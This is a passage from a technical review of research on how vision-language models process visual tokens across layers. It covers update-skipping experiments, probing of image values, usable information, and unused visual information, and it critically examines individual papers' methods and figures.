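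When applied from layer 12 onward, ProxyV needed 46% fewer operations than the normal model and scored slightly higher. ProxyV also adds trainable parameters that only visual tokens use, so the higher score doesn't mean that the original computation did harm. Wu and colleagues describe the score as the gain from these parameters minus the loss from skipping the normal updates, and we can't separate the two in the results from layers 12 and 16. When applied from layer 0, ProxyV recovered only 88.9% of the normal model's score, even with the extra parameters.

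Visual tokens can fit better with the text without becoming more useful. When the small networks replaced both updates from layer 0, a measure of the mismatch between visual and text vectors fell from 3.62 to 3.10. Wu and colleagues suggest that a smaller mismatch is a reason for the performance gains, but this version scored only 65.1%.

### Partial cuts without training

*RedundancyLens* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduced both kinds of update in already trained models without removing either. Each visual token could attend only to the 256 visual tokens before it. For the feed-forward block, the researchers ran a random tenth of the image's tokens through the first half of the block, found the 20% of internal units that responded most strongly on average, and used only those units for the whole image.

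The search for layers to cut started with the last few and then added one layer at a time, each time the one whose reduction did the least damage on a set of validation questions. Cuts to about half of the layers barely lowered scores. With reduced attention in 16 of InternVL2-8B's 32 layers and reduced feed-forward processing in 17, its score fell from 91.6 to 91.3 on DocVQA and from 83.2 to 83.1 on ChartQA. Qwen2-VL-7B's losses were similarly small. Scores fell quickly on most benchmarks once the cuts went beyond half of the layers, and feed-forward cuts did more damage than attention cuts.

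The text could still attend to every visual token throughout, so lost access can't explain the fall. The fall suggests that the finished models rely on the visual updates in the other half of the layers, although some of it may again be due to disruption. Li and colleagues emphasise the half where the cuts did no harm. They argue that a lack of training on images can't explain this result, since Qwen2-VL learned from more than 1.4 trillion tokens of multimodal data. But the cuts are mild. A range of 256 tokens typically covers one tile of the image, so neighbouring patches can still exchange information, and the most active fifth of a feed-forward block may produce most of its output. The layers where the cuts did no harm may therefore still do useful work on visual tokens with less computation.

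### Sink, dead and alive tokens

Fan and colleagues first asked whether all visual tokens carry information about the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they grouped the connector's output vectors by cosine similarity and compared the groups across 10,000 COCO photos. They describe three kinds of token:

| Kind | Properties | Effect of deleting them before the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sink tokens | Nearly the same vector in every photo; unusually long in the encoder, or a target for attention in the language model | Average score rises from 52.7 to 52.8 |
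| Dead tokens, about 30% of all | Nearly the same vector in every photo; receive little attention | Average score rises from 52.7 to 53.7 |
| Alive tokens, about 60% of all | Differ between photos; lie close to word embeddings | Average score falls from 52.7 to 50.1 when as many alive tokens as there are dead ones are deleted |

Sink tokens draw attention without contributing content. In the language model, the vectors of a few visual tokens come to point in almost the same direction as that of the marker that opens the text, mainly because of the feed-forward block in the second layer. When Fan and colleagues deleted these tokens, the attention moved to similar tokens in the system prompt. The tokens with unusually long vectors in CLIP are a different group, which the language model largely ignores. Their vectors were nearly identical across 1,000 photos (similarity above 0.99), so they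 can hardly summarize each image.

Dead tokens stay almost unchanged through all the layers, so any average over LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens makes the informative ones look more stable than they are. Deleting the dead tokens raised the score for locating objects from 54.0 to 57.7, so they must have affected the model's answers somehow.

The division doesn't hold for all vision-language models. LLaVA-1.5-13B shows nearly the same groups, but Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL lack the repetitive clusters. Fan and colleagues attribute the clusters to the CLIP encoder, where dead tokens become distinct around layer 21 of 24.

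An alive token may not be readable as an object's name. After the early layers, the embedding lens finds the name in only about 10% of the tokens inside an object's box.

### How much one patch can hold

Fan and colleagues tested what a single visual token can hold by making 70 images in which one small object or piece of text fitted exactly into one patch. They asked the model to identify the item, name its colour and say how many there were. The model recognised six objects and gave the correct colour and count for five of them. It could read short strings such as "Fu" and even "Jack", but often failed on strings like "gb" that the language model splits into several word pieces.

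Fan and colleagues conclude that visual tokens already contain rich detail before they enter the language model. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the model produces its answers after all its layers could have processed the token. CLIP's attention may also have copied information about the object into neighbouring patches, so the answer needn't depend on one token alone.

The model often gave the colour of the background instead of the object's. In one image, it called a digit "green" because of the area around it. Recolouring the background changed the answer, but recolouring the digit blue did not. The paper presents this as a bias that can come from further processing in the language model. The encoder could equally have caused it, since its patches also attend to their surroundings, and the test doesn't distinguish between these causes.

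### Long vectors and weak early updates

Visual tokens often change little in the early layers, probably partly because their vectors are so long. Among the combinations that Krojer and colleagues trained with LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B, some visual tokens had lengths (norms) above 100,000. The longest token in each combination had large values spread across all of its roughly 4,000 dimensions, so a few extreme values can't explain its length.

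Fan and colleagues tested the effect of vector length by multiplying the connector's output by 0.01 before the first layer of LLaVA-1.5. The visual tokens then changed about as much as text tokens in the early layers, but the model became worse at understanding images. They conclude that the connector produces long vectors so that visual tokens bypass redundant early processing.

Each block normalises its input vectors before using them, so making all the visual tokens a hundred times shorter hardly affects what the first attention block computes from them. The block adds the same output to a much shorter vector, which turns that vector further. For example, if a token has a length of 100 and the block adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, the token turns by 3°. After shrinking, the token has a length of 1 and the same addition turns it by 79°.

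The test therefore amplifies the early updates far beyond anything in training, so damage is expected. The damage supports the idea that the tokens' length protects their content from being overwritten, which a model that only carries them would need. It doesn't show that updates of normal strength are useless.

Length alone doesn't determine how fast a token changes, though. In LLaVA-style models, *The Unseen Bias* (2025) found that visual tokens turned more slowly than text tokens, apparently more so where the initial difference in length was larger. But in Ovis 2.5, which builds visual tokens from a learned table of visual embeddings, they turned about as fast as text tokens, even though their average length was 64, compared with 1.38 for text. To turn a vector that is 46 times longer by the same angle, a layer has to add a vector about 46 times longer, which the layers of a language model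 can evidently learn to do.

### Locating objects without attention updates

Fan and colleagues then trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that skipped attention updates to the visual tokens, skipped feed-forward updates to them, or inserted them at a later layer.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
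| Normal | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| No attention updates | 58.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 48.3 |
| No feed-forward updates | 57.8 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| Entry at layer 5 | 58.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 53.3 |
| Entry at layer 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 | 51.3 |

The model without attention updates scored exactly the same as the normal one on general questions, but almost 17 points lower on locating objects, which the paper calls vision-centric tasks. These tasks all come from RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, where the model reads a phrase such as "the man on the left" and must give the coordinates of a box around him. The answer counts as correct if the overlap between the model's box and the correct box is at least half of the total area they cover.

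The correct bounding box depends on which patches belong to the same object and where that object ends. Exchange between patches should be most useful for relations like these, so the result fits the computing account well. But it covers only one kind of vision-centric task and doesn't show that counting or judging depth also needs exchange.

The appendix swaps the main text's labels for the two versions, attributing the large loss to removing feed-forward updates. The main text is probably right, because the appendix table's own caption describes attention as crucial for these tasks. The version with the small loss also scored 1472 on MME and 56.9 on TextVQA, the same as a model without feed-forward updates in *ViCA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by some of the same researchers. The other scores don't all match, so it is likely but not certain that exchange matters most here.

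Having visual tokens enter at layers 4 to 6 improved the localisation score by 2 to 3 points. Fan and colleagues suggest that early layers disrupt spatial information. The gain is weak evidence for this, because deleting dead tokens from the ordinary model raised the same score by 3.7 points without any training.

The loss from removing attention suggests that visual tokens need to exchange information for the model to locate objects. In the late-entry experiment, visual tokens entered at layer 10 and so missed ten layers of both attention and feed-forward updates, yet the model lost only 2 points on this task. The exchange can therefore happen after layer 10 if the model is trained that way, though it may happen earlier in the normal model.

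### Training with fixed visual tokens

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with visual tokens that no layer updates. They also switched off each kind of update in the finished 7B model, so their paper gives the clearest comparison of the two methods. The averages are over nine general benchmarks and are relative to the normal model.

| Updates removed in all layers | Average, finished model | GQA, finished model | Average, trained that way | GQA, trained that way |
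|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 61.9 | 100% | 61.9 |
| Attention | 91.7% | 54.5 | 100.2% | 62.1 |
| Feed-forward | 71.2% | 39.6 | 99.2% | 62.0 |
| Both | – | – | 98.8% | 61.8 |

The average of 71.2% understates how badly the finished model did without feed-forward updates. It scored 39.6 on GQA, almost the same as the 39.1 that Palacios and colleagues measured for this model without any image. The text could still attend to the visual tokens but gained practically nothing from them on this benchmark. Training the model without these updates brought the score back to normal.

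Most of the damage in the finished model comes from removing updates in a few layers. When Liu and colleagues kept the feed-forward updates only in layers 5 to 11, the average was 96.8%, while removing them only in those layers gave 81.8%. For attention, keeping only layers 6 to 11 gave 98.3%, and removing only those gave 95.3%. Text tokens could still attend to the visual tokens in all these runs, so the feed-forward updates in layers 5 to 11 must supply something that later layers use. This is better evidence that LLaVA-1.5 computes on visual tokens than the skipping experiments gave, although the updates could be supplying only a common shift.

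Later updates had little effect on the output, even though the visual tokens kept changing. Cosine similarity indicated that the feed-forward blocks clearly changed these tokens from layer 5 to the last layer, but the output depended mainly on the changes up to layer 11. *Attend, Transform, or Silence* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for two model architectures. Freezing the visual tokens after layer 24, while the text could still attend to them, lowered scores only slightly on four benchmarks, although late visual tokens can change substantially.

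### ViCA's results task by task

The complete ViCA design keeps the visual tokens fixed and lets the text attend to them in only eight of the 7B model's 32 layers. It keeps 97.8% of the average score on the nine general benchmarks with 4.1% of the usual computation on visual tokens, and processes a prompt about 3.5 times as fast. The results differ on more demanding tasks.

| Benchmark | Task | Normal | ViCA | Share kept |
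|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Is an object in the photo? | 86.8 | 86.7 | 99.9% |
| GQA | Everyday scenes | 61.9 | 60.4 | 97.6% |
| TextVQA | Text in photos | 58.2 | 55.5 | 95.4% |
| V* | Small details in photos | 50.3 | 46.6 | 92.6% |
| OCRBench | Reading text of many kinds | 31.4 | 28.7 | 91.4% |
| RefCOCO, test set A | Box around a described object | 63.1 | 40.9 | 64.8% |
| RefCOCOg | Box around a described object | 47.2 | 28.0 | 59.3% |

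Liu and colleagues report that ViCA keeps 74.8% of normal performance on locating objects. This figure averages two measures across five test sets. ViCA keeps about 63% when scored by how much the predicted box overlaps the correct one, and about 87% on a looser measure based on the box's centre. The model usually still finds roughly the right place but draws the wrong box. Finding the place may only require a text position to attend to a patch that matches the phrase, whereas drawing the box requires knowing how far the object extends.

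ViCA restricts both updates to visual tokens and reading from them, so either restriction could explain its lower scores. Fan and colleagues removed attention updates but still let their models read the image in every layer. The models' score fell from 64.5 to 46.0 on RefCOCO test set A and from 47.4 to 32.1 on test set B, while ViCA's fell from 63.1 to 40.9 and from 45.8 to 30.7. Most of ViCA's loss is therefore probably due to the missing exchange between visual tokens.

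General averages can hide such losses, and a single benchmark can inflate them. With fixed visual tokens and unrestricted reading, the 3B model kept 100.3% of its original performance on average, but only because its score on the Chinese version of MMBench rose from 28.6 to 34.9. Without that benchmark, the average would be 97.6%. The 13B model kept 97.4%.

The good results with fixed visual tokens seem to contradict Wu and colleagues, who found that keeping the tokens constant severely degraded performance. The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the difference. Wu and colleagues tested documents and charts at high resolution, with a normal DocVQA score of 68.0. LLaVA-1.5 scores only 21.5, so it can hardly read documents and its score has little room to fall. The relative losses from training without attention were similar. LLaVA-1.5 kept 87% of its DocVQA score in the experiment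 by Fan and colleagues, and the high-resolution model kept 85%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the gap in locating objects and add that videos and sets of images may need more information to pass between visual tokens. They tested only LLaVA-1.5, because newer models would cost much more to retrain and their training data are not always public.

### What retraining can prove

When a model trained without visual updates does as well as the normal one, the task can be solved without them, but the normal model may still use them. In the two-patch example, one model compared the patches at the text position and another let one patch attend to the other. If an experimenter retrained the second model without attention between the patches, it could learn the first model's method and give the same answers, even though the original model depended on that attention.

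The feed-forward results for LLaVA-1.5 seem to be an example of this. On GQA, the finished model lost almost everything it gained from the image, while the retrained one lost nothing. Either the finished model used these updates to process the image and retraining found a substitute, or it needed only their common shift and later layers learned to work without it. Liu and colleagues are right that repeated updates are "largely unnecessary" for a model of this design to answer general questions, but we can't tell from these results which explanation of the finished model is correct.

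Switching off part of a trained model can also lower its score by more than the image had raised it. When Liu and colleagues blocked text from attending to visual tokens in every layer, the GQA score fell to 29.9, about 9 points below the score without an image. Losing the image's information can't explain a score that low, so the block must have disturbed the rest of the computation. The drop in score after switching off a part therefore doesn't directly measure how much useful work that part did.

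How much retraining a model needs gives some indication of what it lost. Chowdhury and colleagues trained their adapters on only 100 examples, so the adapters probably did little more than repair disruption. The retrained LLaVA models were trained on more than a million examples, enough to learn a different way of solving the task.

A loss that remains after retraining is stronger evidence about the normal model. If its attention between visual tokens contributed nothing to locating objects, the same weights would work just as well without that attention, and training without it could find them. But the retrained model scored 37.2, compared with the normal model's 54.0. The normal model therefore very likely uses this attention to locate objects, assuming the labels in the main text are correct. However, training without it may have been less effective, and a longer run might close part of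 the gap. The encoder stays fixed in the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, so it can't learn to compensate for the missing attention.

It also makes sense that models can replace feed-forward updates more easily than attention between visual tokens. A feed-forward update processes each token separately, so it adds no information about the image to that token, and new key and value matrices can be trained to make what the token already holds usable at text positions. Without attention between visual tokens, the model has to compute at the text positions which of the 576 patches belong together.

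## Probing the image values that text reads

Removing updates to the visual tokens shows whether the answers depend on those updates, but not what they contribute. To study this, Liu, Kamath and colleagues tested how well the image values at each layer of LLaVA-OneVision 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Llama-3-LLaVA-NeXT 8B support visual tasks. They used values instead of full token vectors because text positions receive only the values, and a question placed after the image can't change them.

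### Six visual tasks

LLaVA-OneVision 7B has 28 layers, each with 28 query heads that share four sets of keys and values. Every visual token therefore has 112 image values, each with 128 numbers, compared with 3,584 in the token's full vector.

Liu and colleagues scored all 112 values on six tasks, only the first of which involved training. The table compares the best value with the connector's output and with the original version of SigLIP, the encoder that LLaVA-OneVision's developers continued to train together with the rest of the model.

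| Dataset | Task and method | Connector's output | Best image value | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-5i | Separate an object from the background, using a linear classifier trained on five examples | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| MSRC | Find the kind of object that several photos share, by clustering patches | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| ImageNet-S | Mark the patches that best match a class name | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
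| RefCOCO | Mark the patches that best match a phrase | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| SPair71K | Match a point on an object to the same point in another photo, by nearest neighbour | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| DAVIS | Follow an object through a video, by nearest neighbour | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The first four scores measure overlap with the correct region, and SPair71K counts correctly matched points. DAVIS averages a score for the object's area and one for its outline. (The 65.8 seems to be a small error, because the two reported components average 64.9.)

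The best value beat the connector's output on every task, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the language model refines the visual information it receives. The original SigLIP also beat the connector's output on every task, so further training, the connector or both made the features less suitable for these tests. On the first three tasks, the best value still scored below the original SigLIP.

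### How the scores change with depth

Averaged over the segmentation tasks, the best value in each layer improves over roughly the first two thirds of the network and then worsens steeply. The peak is at layers 14 to 15 according to the paper's main text, but around layer 17 or 18 according to its descriptions of individual tasks. The same rise and fall occurs in all three models.

The average hides large differences between tasks. With class names and phrases, the scores rise steadily to the peak. On Pascal-5i and MSRC, they start fairly high, dip, and recover by about layer 17. On the two matching tasks, they start near the level of the connector's output, jump between layers 7 and 10, and then decline.

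The steady rise on ImageNet-S and RefCOCO may come partly from the text. Liu and colleagues compared each image value with a vector for the last token of the class name or phrase, computed by the same model. In "the man on the left", the vector for "left" takes several layers to incorporate the rest of the phrase, so the match could improve with depth even if the image values did not. The other four tasks don't have this problem.

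Liu and colleagues suggest that the late decline occurs because the last layers shift to producing text. Another likely reason is that training hardly penalises a decline there, since the text tokens have already received most of the image information they use.

### The best of 112 values

The connector's output is scored once on each task, while the language model's result is the best of 112 scores, and the paper doesn't mention choosing the best value on separate data. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If all 112 values were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 1 point, the highest would still be about 2.5 points above the true level on average. An effect of that size could produce the whole gain on Pascal-5i, but not the 9.2-point gain on SPair71K. It also favours the language model over SigLIP, so it is unlikely to be why SigLIP scored higher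 on the other three tasks.

Some of the 112 values may be better for a simpler reason. Each is a small part of the token's content, and a small part can work better than the whole. Suppose each patch's token has two numbers, one for the body part (1 for an ear, −1 for a paw) and one for brightness. The reference point is an ear in sunlight, (1, 4). The other photo has an ear in the shade, (1, 1), and a paw in sunlight, (−1, 4). By cosine similarity, the paw is the better match, with 0.88 against 0.86 for the ear. A value matrix that keeps only the first number matches the reference to the ear instead, although the token hasn't changed.

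The first layer provides a check for this, because its values are linear maps of the connector's normalised output, computed before any layer has updated the tokens. On ImageNet-S, the best value appears to beat the connector's output from the earliest layers on, so some of the gain there probably comes from the value matrices or from having several values to choose from.

The matching tasks are stronger evidence for the computing account. In the earliest layers, the best of four values did no better than the connector's output. Scores then jumped at layers 7 to 10, where there were still four values to choose from, so having more attempts can't explain the jump. Differences between the layers' value matrices could still explain it, as in the two-patch example.

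Liu and colleagues could have settled this by applying layer 10's value matrices to the connector's original vectors. If those values had also scored about 46, the updates that earlier layers make to the visual tokens would have been unnecessary for this task. It seems more likely that the updates were needed, since Palacios and colleagues found that another OneVision model's answers depend on what layers 6 to 12 add to its visual tokens. But the two models differ in language model and size, so the overlap between layers could be a coincidence.

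### Accessible and total information

Even if the updates cause the whole improvement, the tokens don't contain more information about the image than before. Let Y be any property of the image, X all the visual tokens at the input, and Z all the visual tokens at a later layer. With fixed weights and no text before the image, Z is a function of X, and the data processing inequality applies:

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

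*I* is mutual information, which measures how much an observer with unlimited computing power could learn about one quantity from another. The weights can contribute general knowledge, such as what ears look like, but they are the same for every image, so they add no information about a particular one. One token can gain information about the image from other tokens through attention, but the whole set can't gain any.

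What can increase is the information that a limited reader is able to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. It contains the enemy's plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. The paper defines usable information relative to a set V of allowed predictors:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. In the earlier example, a patch may have either of two features, and the task is to predict whether it has exactly one. Suppose V is the set of linear classifiers and all four combinations are equally common. Seeing the two features then doesn't lower a linear classifier's average loss, so the usable information is 0 bits. After a feed-forward block writes the answer as a separate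 direction, the usable information is 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise notes that features in general can make information more usable without creating any.

The score of 46.1 on SPair71K therefore means that nearest-neighbour matching works better on that value than on the connector's output. This could be the kind of useful work that the computing account describes. However, the text positions receive weighted sums of image values and never match patches between photos. The changes that improve matching may therefore differ from the changes that help the text positions.

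Liu and colleagues found that, across five models, those with better values for segmentation also scored higher on 3,658 perception questions. This correlation may arise because newer and larger models tend to be better at most things. The largest LLaVA-OneVision also has eight sets of keys and values per layer, while the smallest has two, so the largest has more chances to produce a high maximum segmentation score.

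### Text before the image

Text placed before an image can change the image's values. *Visual Cache Reuse for Efficient Multimodal Inference* (2026) describes this as a practical obstacle because a system that stores image keys and values can't simply reuse them after different text. Liu and colleagues used this effect to test whether the layers adapt their processing of an image to a prompt.

A text prefix came before each image or pair. It was a caption for the RefCOCO photos, the object's name for the SPair71K pairs, and the time of day and type of road for the BDD-10K driving scenes. One control used an unrelated sentence about croissants and tea on a wooden table, and another gave the wrong object or type of scene.

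| Text before the image | RefCOCO | SPair71K | City street by day | Highway at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 46.1 | 69.7 | 63.4 |
| Relevant | 65.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Unrelated | 64.4 | 45.8 | 68.9 | 63.2 |
| Wrong | – | 44.9 | 68.5 | 62.1 |

The fairest comparison is between relevant and unrelated text, because both add words. Relevant text was better in all four tests, by 0.7 to 1.5 points in three and by 5 points for highways at night. The meaning of the prefix affects the result, so the layers evidently do more than apply a fixed transformation to each image's visual tokens.

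This doesn't show that the layers extract more from the picture, though. A caption or an object's name is a second source of information, so the data processing inequality no longer limits the tokens to the information in the encoder's output.

The large gain on highways could also come from a shift that is the same for every patch. Suppose the score of a class is the dot product v · c of an image value v and the class's text vector c. If the prefix adds a vector s to every value, the score becomes v · c + s · c. The second term changes the class's score by the same amount in every patch. On a highway image, this could make road and sky more likely and pavements less likely, even if the values contain no more information about any particular patch.

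### Image keys that barely vary

Liu and colleagues also found image keys that hardly depend on the image. For each of the 112 sets of keys in LLaVA-OneVision, they measured the variance across 1,000 COCO photos. The variances clustered around 200 and 600. They called the 42 sets with variances below 450 input-agnostic, including all 16 in the first four layers and 14 in the last ten layers.

They then used attention knockout to stop text from reading the image through these keys in one part of the network at a time. The scores are F1 on POPE, the yes/no test of whether an object is in a photo.

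| Input-agnostic keys blocked | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 87.9 |
| Early layers | 65.1 | 69.1 |
| Middle layers | 77.9 | 82.4 |
| Late layers | 81.2 | 89.2 |

Blocking the late input-agnostic keys improved both models. In LLaVA-OneVision, blocking the same number of late keys that vary between photos lowered the score to 77.4, and blocking a random selection gave 78.6. It also did better on MME questions about counts, colours and positions with the input-agnostic keys blocked.

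Liu and colleagues conclude from this that the values belonging to these keys probably contain artefacts. But the experiment can't distinguish bad values from bad selection. When the keys are nearly the same for every photo, a text position gives the same patches the same weights whatever they show. The mixture could then mislead the model even if every value were accurate. Both benchmarks also consist of yes/no questions, so part of the gain may come from a change in how readily the model answers yes.

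The damage in the early layers is harder to reconcile with the view that text doesn't need the image there. In the first four layers, text positions can hardly select patches by their content, but they apparently still get useful information from the image. This fits the finding by Zhang, Yadav and colleagues that information flows to the question tokens first from the whole image and only later from the relevant objects. It also fits Qwen2.5-VL's large loss when the image enters only at layer 4.

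### Correct values and wrong answers

If a task can be done from the image values alone, the model should be able to do it. Liu and colleagues tested this by running the same tasks on the image values and on the full model. For art style and visual similarity, the model had to choose which of two images was more like a reference image. The probe averaged each image's values and chose the image whose average had the higher cosine similarity to the reference's average.

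| Task | Questions | Full model right | Values right | Values right, model wrong | Values wrong, model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points | 200 | 36.0% | 41.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Art style | 234 | 53.8% | 81.1% | 33.3% | 6.0% |
| Visual similarity | 271 | 79.3% | 91.1% | 18.5% | 6.7% |

(The accuracy of the values can be calculated from the other columns.) For a third of all the art-style questions, probing the values gave the right answer while the model gave a wrong one. Liu and colleagues count these as cases where the model has visual information but doesn't use it.

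Lucky guesses inflate the 33.3% figure for the art questions. The model got 46.2% of them wrong, and random guessing would have been right on half of those, or 23.1% of all the art questions. If the probe guesses whenever the values contain nothing useful, the values held usable information that the model didn't use in about 20% of the questions. The same correction lowers the visual similarity figure from 18.5% to about 16%. In the matching task, the probe apparently searched the whole photo instead of choosing between four options, so luck matters less, but the unused share is only 7.5%.

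The paper doesn't specify which of the 112 values it used for these comparisons. If the researchers picked the value that scored best on these same questions, that would raise its score, but not by enough to explain 81.1% on art style. The best of 112 independent guessers would typically score only about 58% on 234 questions.

The probe's task is also easier than the model's. The researchers chose to judge art style by average similarity, separated the images and made the comparison themselves. The model has to interpret the question, compare two sets of patches and link the result to an option. So the information may go unused because no text position reads it, or because no part of the model makes the comparison needed to use it.

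### Where accuracy falls between encoder and answer

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, made a similar comparison with the vision encoder itself. They used four vision-language models that combine Vicuna with different encoders. By their account, training had changed only the connector, so each encoder was the same inside the model as on its own. On most tasks they tested the encoder by comparing its feature vectors directly, while for depth they trained a small network on top of it. These are the results for DINOv2:

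| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two views of a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match the same part of two objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Say which object is closer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
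| Find the image with a different object | 32.5% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On most of these tasks, the full model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one, and it favored similar answer letters in both cases. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it was never the best of the four. Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model, also mostly did worse than their encoders.

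To find where the accuracy is lost, Fu and colleagues applied the same direct comparisons on four tasks after the connector and after each language-model layer. Accuracy generally did not drop much until the last layer, where it fell sharply for DINOv2's features on the art-style and function-matching tasks. The visual tokens therefore still contained the information the tasks required, in a form that a simple comparison could use, when the text tokens could attend to them.

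This result looks more like carrying than the jump Liu and colleagues found on SPair71K does. Training may explain the difference, because only LLaVA-OneVision's language model had learned from images. Fu and colleagues also tested each layer's whole token vector, while Liu and colleagues picked the best of many smaller values.

Fu and colleagues trained 1, 5 or 10 extra vectors to go before the prompt, using 1,000 examples of each task. Accuracy improved only slightly, so the prompts were not the main problem. The researchers then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples, with 16.7 million trainable parameters in each case. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped most. It also brought the frequency of each letter in the model's answers much closer to its frequency in the correct answers. On the task of matching parts of objects, the total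 variation distance between the two sets of frequencies (0 if they are the same) fell from 0.337 to 0.078, whereas it was 0.39 after fine-tuning the encoder or the connector.

They conclude that the language model's ability to use visual information is the bottleneck. After fine-tuning, the model attended more to the marked points and their labels, especially in layers 4 to 6, which suggests that it got better at reading the visual tokens. But the fine-tuned weights also update those tokens, so better processing of them may have contributed.

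The comparison is also unequal, which probably exaggerates the bottleneck. For the matching tasks, the researchers located the marked points and compared the encoder's features there. The full model got both photos stitched into one small image, 224 pixels high, and had to find the points and read the letters beside them. Some of its errors may be failures to read a label. Models that accept several images separately avoid the stitching. On the task of finding the different object, Qwen-VL scored 43%, clearly above guessing, but LLaVA-NeXT and Phi-3 scored only 34% and 32%.

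### Visual information present but unused

Errors of perception are still common in much stronger models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 current models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The questions came from a search for tasks that at least one of five earlier models got wrong, so the 73% applies to this collection and not to ordinary use. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger set of visual questions that people can solve, the best of eight models got 65.6% right within three tries.

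Neither benchmark can tell whether the visual tokens lacked the information or the model failed to use it. Veikherman and colleagues tried to separate these cases, and their lower bound shows what such an estimate has to assume. Their classifier found no evidence of the correct answer in 15.6% of LLaVA-1.6's errors. They then added noise to the object in each photo and measured how often it found none. The bound is

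share of errors with unused information ≥ 1 − (misses on the original photos) / (misses on the noisy photos)

For LLaVA, the bound of 77.5% implies that the classifier missed the evidence in about 69% of the noisy photos. The bound holds only if the classifier fails to find the evidence at least as often when it is absent. Even then, the bound includes information that becomes readable too late for the text to use.

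Models sometimes answer wrongly even though the correct visual information has reached the text positions. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies images that contradict a familiar count, and trains probes on the last position of the prompt. When Qwen models gave the familiar but wrong number, the probes assigned the true count a probability above 50% at some middle layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. In these cases the visual tokens had apparently supplied the correct count, and the error arose later. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* reports a similar result for images such as a blue banana. A probe could detect the blue equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow".

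*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) warns that a probe can exploit information that the model doesn't use successfully when it generates an answer. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, tested this on POPE. In 68 to 91% of errors, depending on the model, the logit lens ranked the correct answer first at the last position in at least one middle layer. Zhang then replaced vectors in these failed runs with vectors from runs where the model had answered correctly. This almost never corrected the error.

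But on yes/no questions, the design makes this outcome nearly inevitable. Zhang paired only questions with different correct answers, so if the failed run answered "no" when the correct answer was "yes", the other run had correctly answered "no". Inserting that run's vectors should only push the model further towards "no". The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the readable answers affect the output.

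Shahgir, Chen and colleagues argue that this information goes unused because training mainly teaches the models to turn visual information into text concepts. In their view, this is why the models can reason about things that have a name but struggle to match points or reason about unfamiliar objects. The results on SPair71K fit this explanation. The two ends of a plain stick may have different image values, but no word tells them apart, and training to produce captions and short answers rarely requires a model to compare them.

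## Moving late visual tokens back to early layers

Some information in visual tokens may go unused because it becomes usable too late, after text positions have already received most of the image information they use. Back-patching tests this by copying visual tokens from later layers back into early ones.

The method comes from work on text models. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied two-step questions, such as identifying an inventor and then naming the inventor's mother. The models completed the first step in their lower layers and the second in their upper ones. When a model failed, it may have identified the inventor only after passing the layers that could retrieve the mother's name. Copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one often produced the correct answer.

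With images, the experimenter proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the image and question, and store the visual tokens after a late layer s.
2. Run it again up to an earlier layer d, and replace the visual tokens there with the stored ones.
3. Continue through the remaining layers as usual.

The text positions can then read the late tokens from layer d + 1 onwards. The visual tokens also go through layers d + 1 to s a second time. With s = 20 and d = 5 in a 28-layer model, each visual token gets 43 layers of updates instead of 28.

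If the layers left visual tokens unchanged, the stored tokens would equal the ones they replace, and back-patching would have no effect. A gain in accuracy therefore shows that the layers change the tokens. It doesn't rule out that the layers only carry the tokens and add the same shift to each one, because back-patching would add that shift early, which could improve accuracy by making the tokens easier for early layers to use.

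### The same tasks in images and text

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used back-patching in *Same Task, Different Circuits* to find out why models often do a task better in text than in an image. They built five tasks in both forms:

- **Counting:** how many objects of one kind there are in a list of seven words, or in a generated picture of the same objects.
- **Arithmetic:** a calculation with two two-digit numbers, typed or printed in an image.
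- **Ordering:** the colour of, say, the third of four objects from the left, in a sentence or a rendered scene.
- **Factual recall:** an athlete's sport, a musician's instrument or a landmark's country, with the person or place named or pictured.
- **Sentiment:** whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral, from a caption or a generated picture.

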